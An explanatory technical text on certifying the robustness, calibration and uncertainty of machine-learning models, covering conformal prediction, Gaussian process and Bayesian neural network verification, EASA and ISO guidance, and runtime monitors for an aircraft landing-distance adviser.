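On ImageNet, with an error rate of 10 percent and an ε of 0.02, the sets contained 111 of the 1,000 classes on average and covered 97.4 percent of the unaltered test images. A competing method based on randomized smoothing, with 1,024 noisy copies per image, put all 1,000 classes in every set and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the first method. The team tested the competing method on only 500 images and its own on 50,000, but its own method still averaged 118.5 classes on a sample of 500. The networks also differed,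 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Lipschitz bound. A list of 111 possible classes is of little use to a driver. The allowed change is also small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.02 lets a single value change by only about 5 of its 255 brightness steps.

Another approach keeps the smaller, ordinary sets and measures how much coverage an attacker could remove. The engineer takes fresh evaluation cases and counts those whose correct class would remain in the set even if its score rose by Lε. Suppose 4,250 of 5,000 cases pass at some ε. After an allowance for sampling error, the proven coverage under attack is about 82 percent. The probability that the bound fails for even one value of ε is 1 in 10,000. Massena and colleagues use separate evaluation cases because they found that earlier proofs of this kind had mistakenly used the calibration cases twice.

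### Certified calibration

A certificate that a classifier's decision won't change under attack doesn't guarantee that its confidence will stay calibrated. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) altered images to lower the network's probability for the correct class without changing any decisions. On ImageNet, changes of at most 2/255 per colour value raised a conventionally trained network's calibration error from 3.7 to 47.2 percent. Training the network to resist ordinary attacks helped, but another attack of the same size still raised its calibration error from 9.0 to 13.5 percent.

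Randomized smoothing can bound how much an attack changes a classifier's confidence, as well as certify that its decision won't change. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, each with confidence 0.9, and nine are correct, so its calibration error is zero. If the certificates allow each confidence to move anywhere between 0.8 and 0.95, an attacker does the most damage to calibration by lowering the confidence of the nine correct predictions to 0.8 and raising that of the wrong one to 0.95.

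The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In this attack it rises from 0.09 to 0.126, the worst value the limits allow. The calibration error rises from zero to 27.5 points because the correct and wrong predictions now fall into different bins.

Finding the worst calibration error is much harder for thousands of predictions, since the attacker can also choose which bin each one falls into. Emde and colleagues use an approximate search, which can miss the maximum. Their "approximate certified calibration error" may therefore be lower than the true worst case, so it isn't a certificate in the strict sense. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. Each row compares models with similar certified accuracy, and the last column shows the better of two training methods that use attacks on calibration.

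| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst calibration error found, standard robust training | Same, after calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

Calibration training helps at larger radii, but an error above 40 points leaves the model's confidence nearly meaningless. On ImageNet, the improvement was only 1 to 2 percent.

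### The same wrapper on a Gaussian process

Conformal prediction works with any model, so an engineer can also use it to correct a Gaussian process whose kernel may be wrong. The score is the absolute error divided by the predicted standard deviation of a new measurement. If the Gaussian assumptions hold, 90 percent of these ratios lie below about 1.64. If the 90th smallest of 99 ratios is instead 2.5, the 90 percent interval at x = 1 in the two-point example widens from 0.79 ± 1.0 to 0.79 ± 1.5.

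The corrected interval remains continuous. With the earlier limits on the mean and standard deviation, each of its edges changes by at most 1.06 + 2.5 = 3.56 per unit of input.

SafeOpt chooses each trial based on earlier results, so its trials are not exchangeable and ordinary conformal prediction can't guarantee its safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) uses an online method instead. This method needs neither the correct kernel nor a bound on the RKHS norm, but the engineer has to accept some unsafe trials.

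Suppose 15 unsafe trials out of 50 are acceptable. The software keeps a running total, A, that starts at zero. In one configuration, each unsafe trial raises A by 1.45 and each safe one lowers it by 0.55. The multiplier β, which sets the width of the Gaussian process's band, grows with A and becomes infinite once A reaches 1. When the band is infinite, the software can only try the starting settings, which the engineer already knows are safe, so the next trial can't be unsafe.

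The guarantee follows from a limit on A. An unsafe trial can happen only while A is below 1, and it adds 1.45 to A, so A never exceeds 2.45. After 50 trials of which u were unsafe, A equals 1.45u − 0.55(50 − u), or roughly 2u − 27.5. Without rounding, the limit on A allows at most 15 unsafe trials. While A is zero or below, β is zero and the band has no width, so the algorithm readily reaches the maximum number of unsafe trials.

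If the safety readings are noisy, the software treats any reading below a small positive threshold as unsafe. With 25 trials, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and an allowed failure probability of 10 percent, that threshold is about 0.26. This version requires a limit on how often large noise occurs, but it still requires no assumption about the function.

Zhang and colleagues tested both algorithms on artificial functions, using a kernel length scale three times too long. SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid all unsafe trials, had a violation rate above 30 percent for much of the run. The conformal version stayed below its 30 percent limit throughout and reached 97.5 percent of the best possible value, compared with 94.5 percent for SafeOpt. With the correct kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations in the noise-free tests.

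The team also used the method to recommend films, counting a recommendation as "unsafe" if the user rated the film below 4 out of 5. A 30 percent error rate may be acceptable for film recommendations, but not for a robot that breaks in its first crash.

As with LoSBO, the guarantee would be the same if a neural network replaced the Gaussian process. A Gaussian process can still make the method more efficient, because error bars that rank inputs well give narrower intervals and waste fewer trials. Unlike the conformal methods, it also gives a guarantee about the true function at a particular unmeasured input, if its kernel is correct. For example, it can justify an error bar at a water depth of exactly 2 millimetres even if no landing has taken place at that depth, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over many landings.

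## Can a model's uncertainty be verified over a whole region of inputs?

If a depth sensor can be off by half a millimetre, an engineer who gets a reading of 2 millimetres needs error bars that hold for every depth from 1.5 to 2.5. A sound error bar at one input provides no information about the input next to it unless something limits how fast the predictions and error bars change. Even sound error bars at every input don't provide a guarantee for the whole region. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, give the example of ten independent outputs, each safe with probability 0.85. The probability that all ten are safe is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 percent.

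A common defence against altered inputs is to reject any input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This works only if every altered input that causes a wrong prediction also has uncertainty above the threshold, but Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that attackers can find adversarial examples with low uncertainty. To guarantee that the defence works over a region of inputs, an engineer has to prove that at every input in the region, either the prediction is right or the uncertainty exceeds the threshold.

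### How far could the function fall nearby?

For a Gaussian process, Cardelli and colleagues bound the probability that the function drops by more than δ somewhere in a region T, compared with its value at a test input x* in T. This probability is at most

exp(−η²/2v), where η = δ − m − c

Here m is the largest fall in the posterior mean within the region, and v is the largest variance of the difference F(x*) − F(x). The term c accounts for taking the worst of infinitely many random values. It grows with the size of the region, the number of input variables and how fast the function can vary. The bound applies only if η is positive.

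In the two-point example, let x* be 1 and let T run from 0.95 to 1.05. The standard deviation of the function's value at x = 1 is 0.60, but that of its slope there is only 0.40, because the measurements on either side constrain it. A fall of more than 0.1 within the region would need a slope steeper than 2 in either direction, which has a probability of about 1 in 50,000. The theorem doesn't establish this, because m + c is about 0.34, which is larger than 0.1. For a fall of more than 0.4, it gives an upper bound of about 2 percent on the probability.

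Cardelli and colleagues applied the method to handwritten digits, using Gaussian processes whose kernels match infinitely wide ReLU networks. They trained their main model on 1,000 images. In three test images, they allowed changes to one small patch at a time, 14 patches in all. Raising the allowed change per pixel from 0.05 to 0.15 almost doubled the bound for some patches and barely affected it for others. These results apply exactly to the Gaussian processes but only approximately to real networks.

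They also calculated the highest variance that an altered patch could produce, relative to the variance at the original image. This ratio rose with the number of training images, but fell rapidly to a plateau as the number of layers increased from one to ten. Rejecting inputs by variance may therefore work less well for deeper models. Even a high maximum wouldn't prove that the defence works, because a different altered image with low variance might still fool the model.

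### Splitting the region

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) bounds the model's decision instead of the functions it averages over. In regression, the decision is the posterior mean, which is a weighted sum of kernel functions. To find a lower bound on the mean, the software replaces each kernel function that has a positive weight with a lower bound, and each one that has a negative weight with an upper bound.

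A simplified version of this method bounds each bump below by a constant. In the two-point example, for all x between 0 and 0.5, the bump centred on 0 is at least 0.882 and the bump centred on 2 is at least 0.135, so the mean is at least 0.941 × 0.882 + 0.369 × 0.135 = 0.88. Cutting the region in half and repeating the calculation on each half raises this lower bound to 0.91, and further cuts bring it towards the true minimum of 0.95. The earlier limit on the slope, 1.06 per unit, guarantees only that the mean is at least 0.46 over the same region.

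This regression certificate ignores the variance, so it doesn't verify the error bars. The method for classification does include them. With two classes and one common choice of link function, the probability of the first class is

Φ(μ / √(1 + s²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and μ and s² are the posterior mean and variance of a hidden score. Suppose that μ lies between 1 and 2 in a region and s² between 0.5 and 3. The lowest mean and the highest variance together give a probability of at least Φ(0.5), or 0.69.

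Splitting the region can help here too, because the lowest mean and the highest variance may occur at different inputs. If one half has a mean of at least 1 and a variance of at most 1, and the other has a mean of at least 1.4 and a variance of at most 3, the guaranteed probability rises to 0.76. Patanè and colleagues prove that this branch-and-bound procedure gets within any chosen error of the true minimum and maximum after finitely many splits. Stopping early still gives valid bounds.

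The number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of inputs that may change. Halving each range once gives 1,024 regions for ten pixels and about 10⁵⁹ for 196. Bounding the variance is also much slower than bounding the mean. With 1,000 training examples and ten input variables, each upper bound on the variance requires optimising over about 12,000 variables.

### Gaussian process classifiers can be fooled

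Patanè and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the digits 3 and 8 apart, using 1,000 images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. It classified about 98 percent of test images correctly. They examined one example from each of four data sets: artificial points, spam emails, digits and clothing. For the digit and the item of clothing, they allowed only about ten pixels to change.

As the allowed change to the input grew, the method found adversarial examples in all four cases. A standard gradient-based attack missed them for the artificial point and the digit, so an engineer relying on it would have wrongly concluded that those two predictions were robust. Four cases are too few to show how common adversarial examples are, but they do show that a smooth kernel and a full posterior don't prevent them.

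The measured robustness also depends on how the posterior is calculated. Classification has no exact formula for the posterior, so the team compared two approximations on 50 test points per data set. For the digits and the artificial points, expectation propagation gave a model about five times as robust as the Laplace approximation did, measured by how far the class probability could move. Expectation propagation is also generally more accurate. With either method, the verifier's proof applies to the approximate model.

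### Boxes of weights

A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over weights, so a verifier has to consider many networks at once. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define *probabilistic safety* as the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output at every input in a region. Their algorithm finds a lower bound in four steps:

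1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and put a box around it, giving each weight a small range.
2. Pass the ranges of the inputs and the weights through the network together to bound the output.
3. Keep the box if every possible output is safe.
4. After many draws, add up the posterior probability of the boxes kept, counting any overlap once.

The network w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) takes inputs between 0.95 and 1.05, and its output must stay below 3. Under the posterior, the weights are independent and normally distributed. w₁ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and w₂ has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2. If both weights are within one standard deviation of their means, the output is at most 2.2 × 1.1 × 1.05 ≈ 2.54, so every network in this box of weights is safe. The box contains 0.683², or 47 percent, of the posterior, so probabilistic safety is at least 47 percent, though the true value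 is above 99 percent.

*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) improves the bound by enlarging each box until the safety check fails. In this example, a box that extends 1.5 standard deviations either side of each mean is still safe and contains 75 percent of the posterior. The paper's better algorithm also uses the gradient to extend the box in directions that move the output away from the limit. If the box reaches 3 standard deviations below each mean and 1.5 above it, it contains 87 percent.

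The difficulty grows with the number of weights. A box extending three standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.7 percent of the probability for one weight, but less than 8 percent for 1,000 independent weights. A digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons has about 102,000 weights, so the box must extend 4.5 standard deviations in each direction to contain half the posterior.

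### An error in the certificates

Wicker and colleagues tested a network with 512 hidden neurons that warns pilots of possible collisions. For four safety requirements, they reported lower bounds of 0.97 to 0.9999 on the probability that the network meets the requirement. The faster method of passing ranges through the network took 26 to 136 seconds per requirement, and a method that gives tighter bounds took 139 to 723 seconds. They also reported useful bounds for digit classifiers with over a million weights.

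The published theorem is correct, but Batten and colleagues later found that the published code didn't implement it and overestimated these probabilities. The code merged the ranges for each weight separately, then multiplied the resulting probabilities. Suppose one safe box contains the lower half of the distribution for each of two weights, and another contains the upper half for each. Together they hold 25 + 25 = 50 percent of the posterior. The code would merge the two halves into the full range for each weight and return 100 percent.

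The table gives the average proven probability for digit classifiers after Batten and colleagues corrected the error. They allowed each method the same number of range calculations per image.

| Hidden layers and neurons per layer | Allowed change per pixel | Fixed boxes | Gradient-guided boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 71.8% |
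| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Calculating the gradients added at most 3.3 percent to the run time. For most networks, the proven values were still below estimates from sampled networks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a brightness step in an ordinary image, so the certificates for the larger networks cover hardly any real changes to an image.

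Most of these networks also have very little uncertainty in their weights. In every row except 2 × 50, the standard deviations are about 0.00001, so networks drawn from the posterior are almost identical. For a similar network with 256 hidden neurons, the proven probability was above 99.9 percent or below 0.1 percent for 89 percent of the correctly classified images. Such results are close to a yes-or-no certificate for a single ordinary network.

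Probabilistic safety can be stricter than a system needs. Suppose ten networks are equally likely and each is wrong at only one input in the region, a different one for each network. No network is safe everywhere, so probabilistic safety is zero, but a majority vote is right at every input. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) therefore also bounds the decision made from the combined prediction, using the same boxes of weights.

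### Reaching a goal without a crash

When a robot plans with a learned model, the prediction for each step becomes the input for the next, so the region of possible inputs keeps changing. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on the probability that the robot reaches a goal within a set number of steps without entering an unsafe state.

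They divide the possible states into cells and work backwards from the goal, whose cells have a value of 1. Suppose the cells around some position have a proven success probability of at least 0.95. If boxes holding 90 percent of the posterior take every state in an earlier cell to those cells, the earlier cell's value is 0.95 × 0.90, multiplied by an allowance for noise. In their experiments, this allowance is 0.99 for each state variable, or 0.96 per step with four variables, so a state ten steps from the goal can't get a certificate above 67 percent, however good the model is.

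The main experiments used a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons to model a point moving around obstacles in a plane. The four state variables were the point's position and velocity along each of two axes. On the hardest task, choosing actions to maximise the proven bound made more than four times as many states certifiable as using a policy learned from data alone. The number of cells limits the method to small problems. With 50 divisions per variable, four variables need 6.25 million cells at each time step and six need almost 16 billion.

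The certificate also assumes that the model draws new weights at every step, which Wicker and colleagues describe as common practice. Real dynamics usually don't change like that. Suppose a robot drifts 0.1 metres to one side at each step, with walls one metre to either side, and the posterior gives equal probability to left and right. If the direction is fixed, the robot will hit a wall at the tenth step. With new weights at each step, most of the predicted drift cancels, so the model gives this collision a probability of only 0.2 percent.

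### A proof about the posterior

None of these methods checks whether the posterior's uncertainty matches reality. If mean-field inference has made the error bars between two clusters of data too narrow, a verifier can prove that they are narrow throughout the gap. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the certificate covers only the finite set of sampled networks, which may represent the exact posterior poorly.

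A Gaussian process has an exact posterior in regression, but the result depends on the kernel. In the two-point example, with a length scale of 1, Cardelli and colleagues' theorem gave no limit on the probability of a fall of 0.1 near x = 1. Refitting the length scale to about 4 reduces the standard deviation of the slope from 0.40 to 0.07, and the theorem then limits the probability of the same fall to far below one in a billion. Both calculations use the same two measurements and are correct for their kernels.

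## What evidence do safety standards ask for?

A company that wants to put a learned model in an aircraft has to convince a regulator that its proofs and tests are good enough. In most of Europe, that regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02), covers systems that assist a human and systems that make decisions a human can override. The paper shows applicants what the agency is likely to expect, but it isn't law. According to the UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, EASA has already received a proposal to embed a neural network in a certification project.

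Aviation regulators don't usually assign a failure probability to conventional software. They require a disciplined development process and treat only hardware as failing at random. For learned models, where the safety assessment is quantitative, EASA wants developers to use test performance to estimate conservatively how often each kind of failure will occur. It acknowledges that connecting machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

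### What a developer has to show

The concept paper sets objectives and suggests ways to meet most of them. Many of the objectives refer to the *operational design domain* (ODD), the range of conditions the model is designed for, such as water depths from 1 to 3 millimetres.

| Topic | Wording of the objective | Suggested method | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" | Learning theory or a large test set | None |
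| Stability | "verification of the stability of the trained model" | Test cases with disturbed inputs | The developer sets it |
| Robustness | "robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" | Test cases, perhaps formal proofs | The developer sets it |
| Operating domain | "define the set of parameters" | Industry standards and expert review | None |
| Confidence | "an indication of the level of confidence" | Measurements or an uncertainty estimate | None |
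| Monitoring in use | "monitor that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries" | For images, a detector of unfamiliar inputs | None |

None of these objectives requires a Lipschitz constant, a maximum calibration error or a minimum coverage. A developer could use any of the three as evidence, but would have to justify the method and the threshold.

The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in use. One formula that EASA gives limits the gap, with probability 1 − δ, to

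√((V ln(2n/V) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family of models can label in every possible way. With V = 10,000, which is small for a neural network, keeping the gap below one percentage point takes about 1.2 billion training examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless there is an unreasonable amount of data, and suggests using a large test set instead. About 15,000 fresh, randomly chosen test cases give the same one-point margin with 95 percent confidence, regardless of model size.

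Both methods limit only the average error, so the model can still make large errors in deep water. EASA recommends looking for regions of the domain where errors are high and adding protection or restrictions there. To check whether the data cover the domain, it suggests dividing the range of each input into intervals and counting the examples in each combination of intervals. Five inputs with ten intervals each already make 100,000 combinations.

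The agency also wants to know how much the trained model depends on chance factors in training, such as random starting weights or errors in the data. A deep ensemble shows the effect of the starting weights directly. Gaussian process regression with a fixed kernel has no random starting weights, and its formula gives the effect of an error in a measurement.

For sensor noise, EASA proposes test cases throughout the domain, including its edges and corners. Lipschitz certificates and verifiers can also cover the points between test cases. EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but considers them limited to small regions for now.

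Developers must also list the sources of uncertainty and label each one aleatoric or epistemic. They must minimise aleatoric uncertainty as far as practical and account for what remains in the safety assessment. They address epistemic uncertainty through the objectives for data and training. However, as with tyre wear, the label depends on which inputs the developer records.

EASA discusses calibration and continuity for *surrogate models*, which are fast learned replacements for slow, detailed simulations. It considers calibration important but sets no limit on the calibration error. It also warns that strong discontinuities can make it hard to build a proper surrogate, a problem that affects Gaussian processes with smooth kernels as well as neural networks.

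EASA will initially reject learned components at the two highest assurance levels for airborne equipment, which are for failures with catastrophic or hazardous effects. The landing model might fall into that class, since its mistakes could send an aircraft off a runway, unless something else protects the landing. The agency also doesn't yet accept models that keep learning in use. That would presumably exclude a Gaussian process that adds each day's landings to its data, even though its update formula is exact.

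### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), an overview prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, lists the first proposal but neither a second one nor a final text.

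EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation". In advanced automation, the human may be far away or absent, so the system can't always hand control to someone on site.

More specific methods may come from industry standards. The aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 and ED-324. In 2024 EASA described their work as still in progress and planned to use it to complete its own list of acceptable methods.

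The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", a step short of a full international standard. It covers inadequate AI outputs as well as software errors and hardware faults, so a network can count as unsafe even if it runs exactly as programmed. Like the aviation guidance, it calls for developers to connect their evidence to the safety of the whole vehicle.

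### One landing model, two assurance cases

Suppose the stopping-distance model advises crews before they land on a 7,000-foot runway in 1 to 3 millimetres of water. Test pilots have made 11 landings at each of these two depths and none in between. The top claim is that the chance of needing more than 7,000 feet stays below an agreed figure. Four narrower claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence with a Gaussian process | What it assumes | Evidence with a network | What it assumes |
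|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors in measured depth hardly change the prediction | Slope limit from the kernel and data | The software matches the exact formulas | Lipschitz certificate | The certifying software is correct |
| The predicted average is close to the true one between tested depths | Uniform error bound | The kernel and the norm bound are valid | Error at tested depths plus limits on both slopes | The limit for the real runway is valid |
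| Stated risks match outcomes | Predictive distribution, checked on new landings | The kernel is suitable and the scatter is Gaussian | Ensemble with conformal intervals | Future landings resemble the calibration landings |
| The system notices unfamiliar conditions | Error bars that widen away from the data | The length scale isn't too long and the inputs include what changed | Range checks and ensemble disagreement | Unfamiliar conditions fall outside the ranges or make the members disagree |

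Some of this evidence, such as the conformal intervals and the slope argument, would work in either case.

The assumptions can affect the final figure more than the choice of model does. Suppose the Gaussian process starts from a rough formula that happens to match both tested averages, and that the formula's error elsewhere has a standard deviation of 600 feet. At 2 millimetres, the process predicts 6,100 feet. With a length scale of 1 millimetre, the epistemic standard deviation of that prediction is about 360 feet. Combined with the usual scatter of 200 feet, this gives a one in 70 chance of needing more than 7,000 feet. With a length scale of 4 millimetres, the epistemic standard deviation falls to 51 feet and the chance to about one in 150,000.

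The network's case has the same weakness. If the true average changes by at most 600 feet per millimetre, it can't exceed 6,200 feet at a depth of 2 millimetres. If we also treat the tested averages as exact and the scatter as Gaussian, the chance of a long landing is at most about one in 32,000. With a limit of 1,000 feet per millimetre, the average could be as high as 6,600 feet and the chance as high as one in 44. This calculation doesn't use the network's prediction.

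Testing at 2 millimetres is probably the best response to either problem. Eleven landings there would determine the average to within a standard deviation of about 60 feet, without any assumption about length scales or slopes. The very small probabilities would still depend on the assumption of Gaussian tails. Proving a risk of one in 150,000 from landings alone would take about 450,000 without a failure.

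When uncertainty is too high, either system can withhold its prediction, and the crew then uses the published multiplier for water deeper than 3 millimetres. In the earlier example this gives 8,700 feet, so the aircraft goes elsewhere. This fallback needs evidence too, since the NTSB found that tyres can have much less grip in heavy rain than official methods assume.

A handover must also come early enough for the human to act on it. A warning about runway length, for example, is much less useful after touchdown than before. Rueß and Burton include the fallback to a human among an AI system's uncertainties, and their main example is a car that brakes when its driver may no longer be able to avoid a crash.

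### A monitor needs its own evidence

A *runtime monitor* checks a model while it is in use and triggers the fallback when something looks wrong. For the landing model, the monitor could check whether the depth is between 1 and 3 millimetres, whether the predicted distance is plausible and whether the epistemic standard deviation is below a limit. EASA notes that checking the boundaries of a domain can be fairly simple with a few numerical inputs but much harder with images.

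Suppose the limit on the standard deviation is 400 feet and the water is 6 millimetres deep. With a length scale of 1 millimetre, the Gaussian process gives a standard deviation of 600 feet, so the monitor triggers the fallback. With a length scale of 4 millimetres, the standard deviation is only about 310 feet, so the monitor doesn't trigger it. A length scale that is too long therefore makes the prediction overconfident and keeps the uncertainty check from catching it. The simple range check still works because it doesn't use the kernel. EASA says protective functions may have to be independent of the learned component.

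A monitor's benefit depends on how many dangerous errors it misses. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error in one landing in 1,000. If the monitor catches 90 percent of those errors, one landing in 10,000 still gets a dangerous prediction without an alarm. If it catches half, the figure is one in 2,000.

Measuring the missed-alarm rate requires dangerous errors, which a good model seldom makes. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor catches at least 90 percent of them, an engineer needs 29 such errors and no misses. At one error per 1,000 landings, collecting 29 takes about 29,000 landings. Showing that the monitor catches at least 99 percent takes 299 errors with no misses, or roughly 300,000 landings. Simulated errors are much easier to collect, but the engineer then has to show that the monitor would respond to real ones in the same way.

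Lowering the limit on uncertainty catches more errors but also needlessly diverts more aircraft. If false alarms are frequent, crews may stop taking alarms seriously. They may also treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the prediction is right, and EASA lists such over-reliance among the human errors that AI systems can cause.

Developers who use a second model as the monitor still need evidence. If a Gaussian process and a network each fail once in 1,000 landings and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million landings. A correlation of only 0.1 between their failures raises this to about one in 10,000. Some correlation is likely because both models would probably be trained on the same test landings. EASA asks developers who rely on redundancy to check that the errors are uncorrelated.

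### Guarantees relative to a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees about their effects on the world. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

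For the landing adviser, the world model would describe how stopping distance depends on water, tyres and pilots. The specification might allow one overrun in 30,000 landings, and the verifier would have to cover every condition in the domain. This would link the separate claims in the table to whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

The main objection is that somebody must validate the world model. The slope limit of 600 feet per millimetre is itself a very small world model, and a proof based on it would meet this specification at a depth of 2 millimetres. If the true limit is 1,000 feet per millimetre, the proof is still mathematically correct, but the risk could be one in 44.

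Supporters can reply that a world model may include its own uncertainty, and that experts can inspect explicit assumptions more easily than millions of network weights. This argument is strong for a model of tyres on wet asphalt, which engineers can compare with test landings. It is weaker for an AI system whose effects depend on how people respond to it, because validating the world model would mean predicting their behaviour in situations that haven't occurred.
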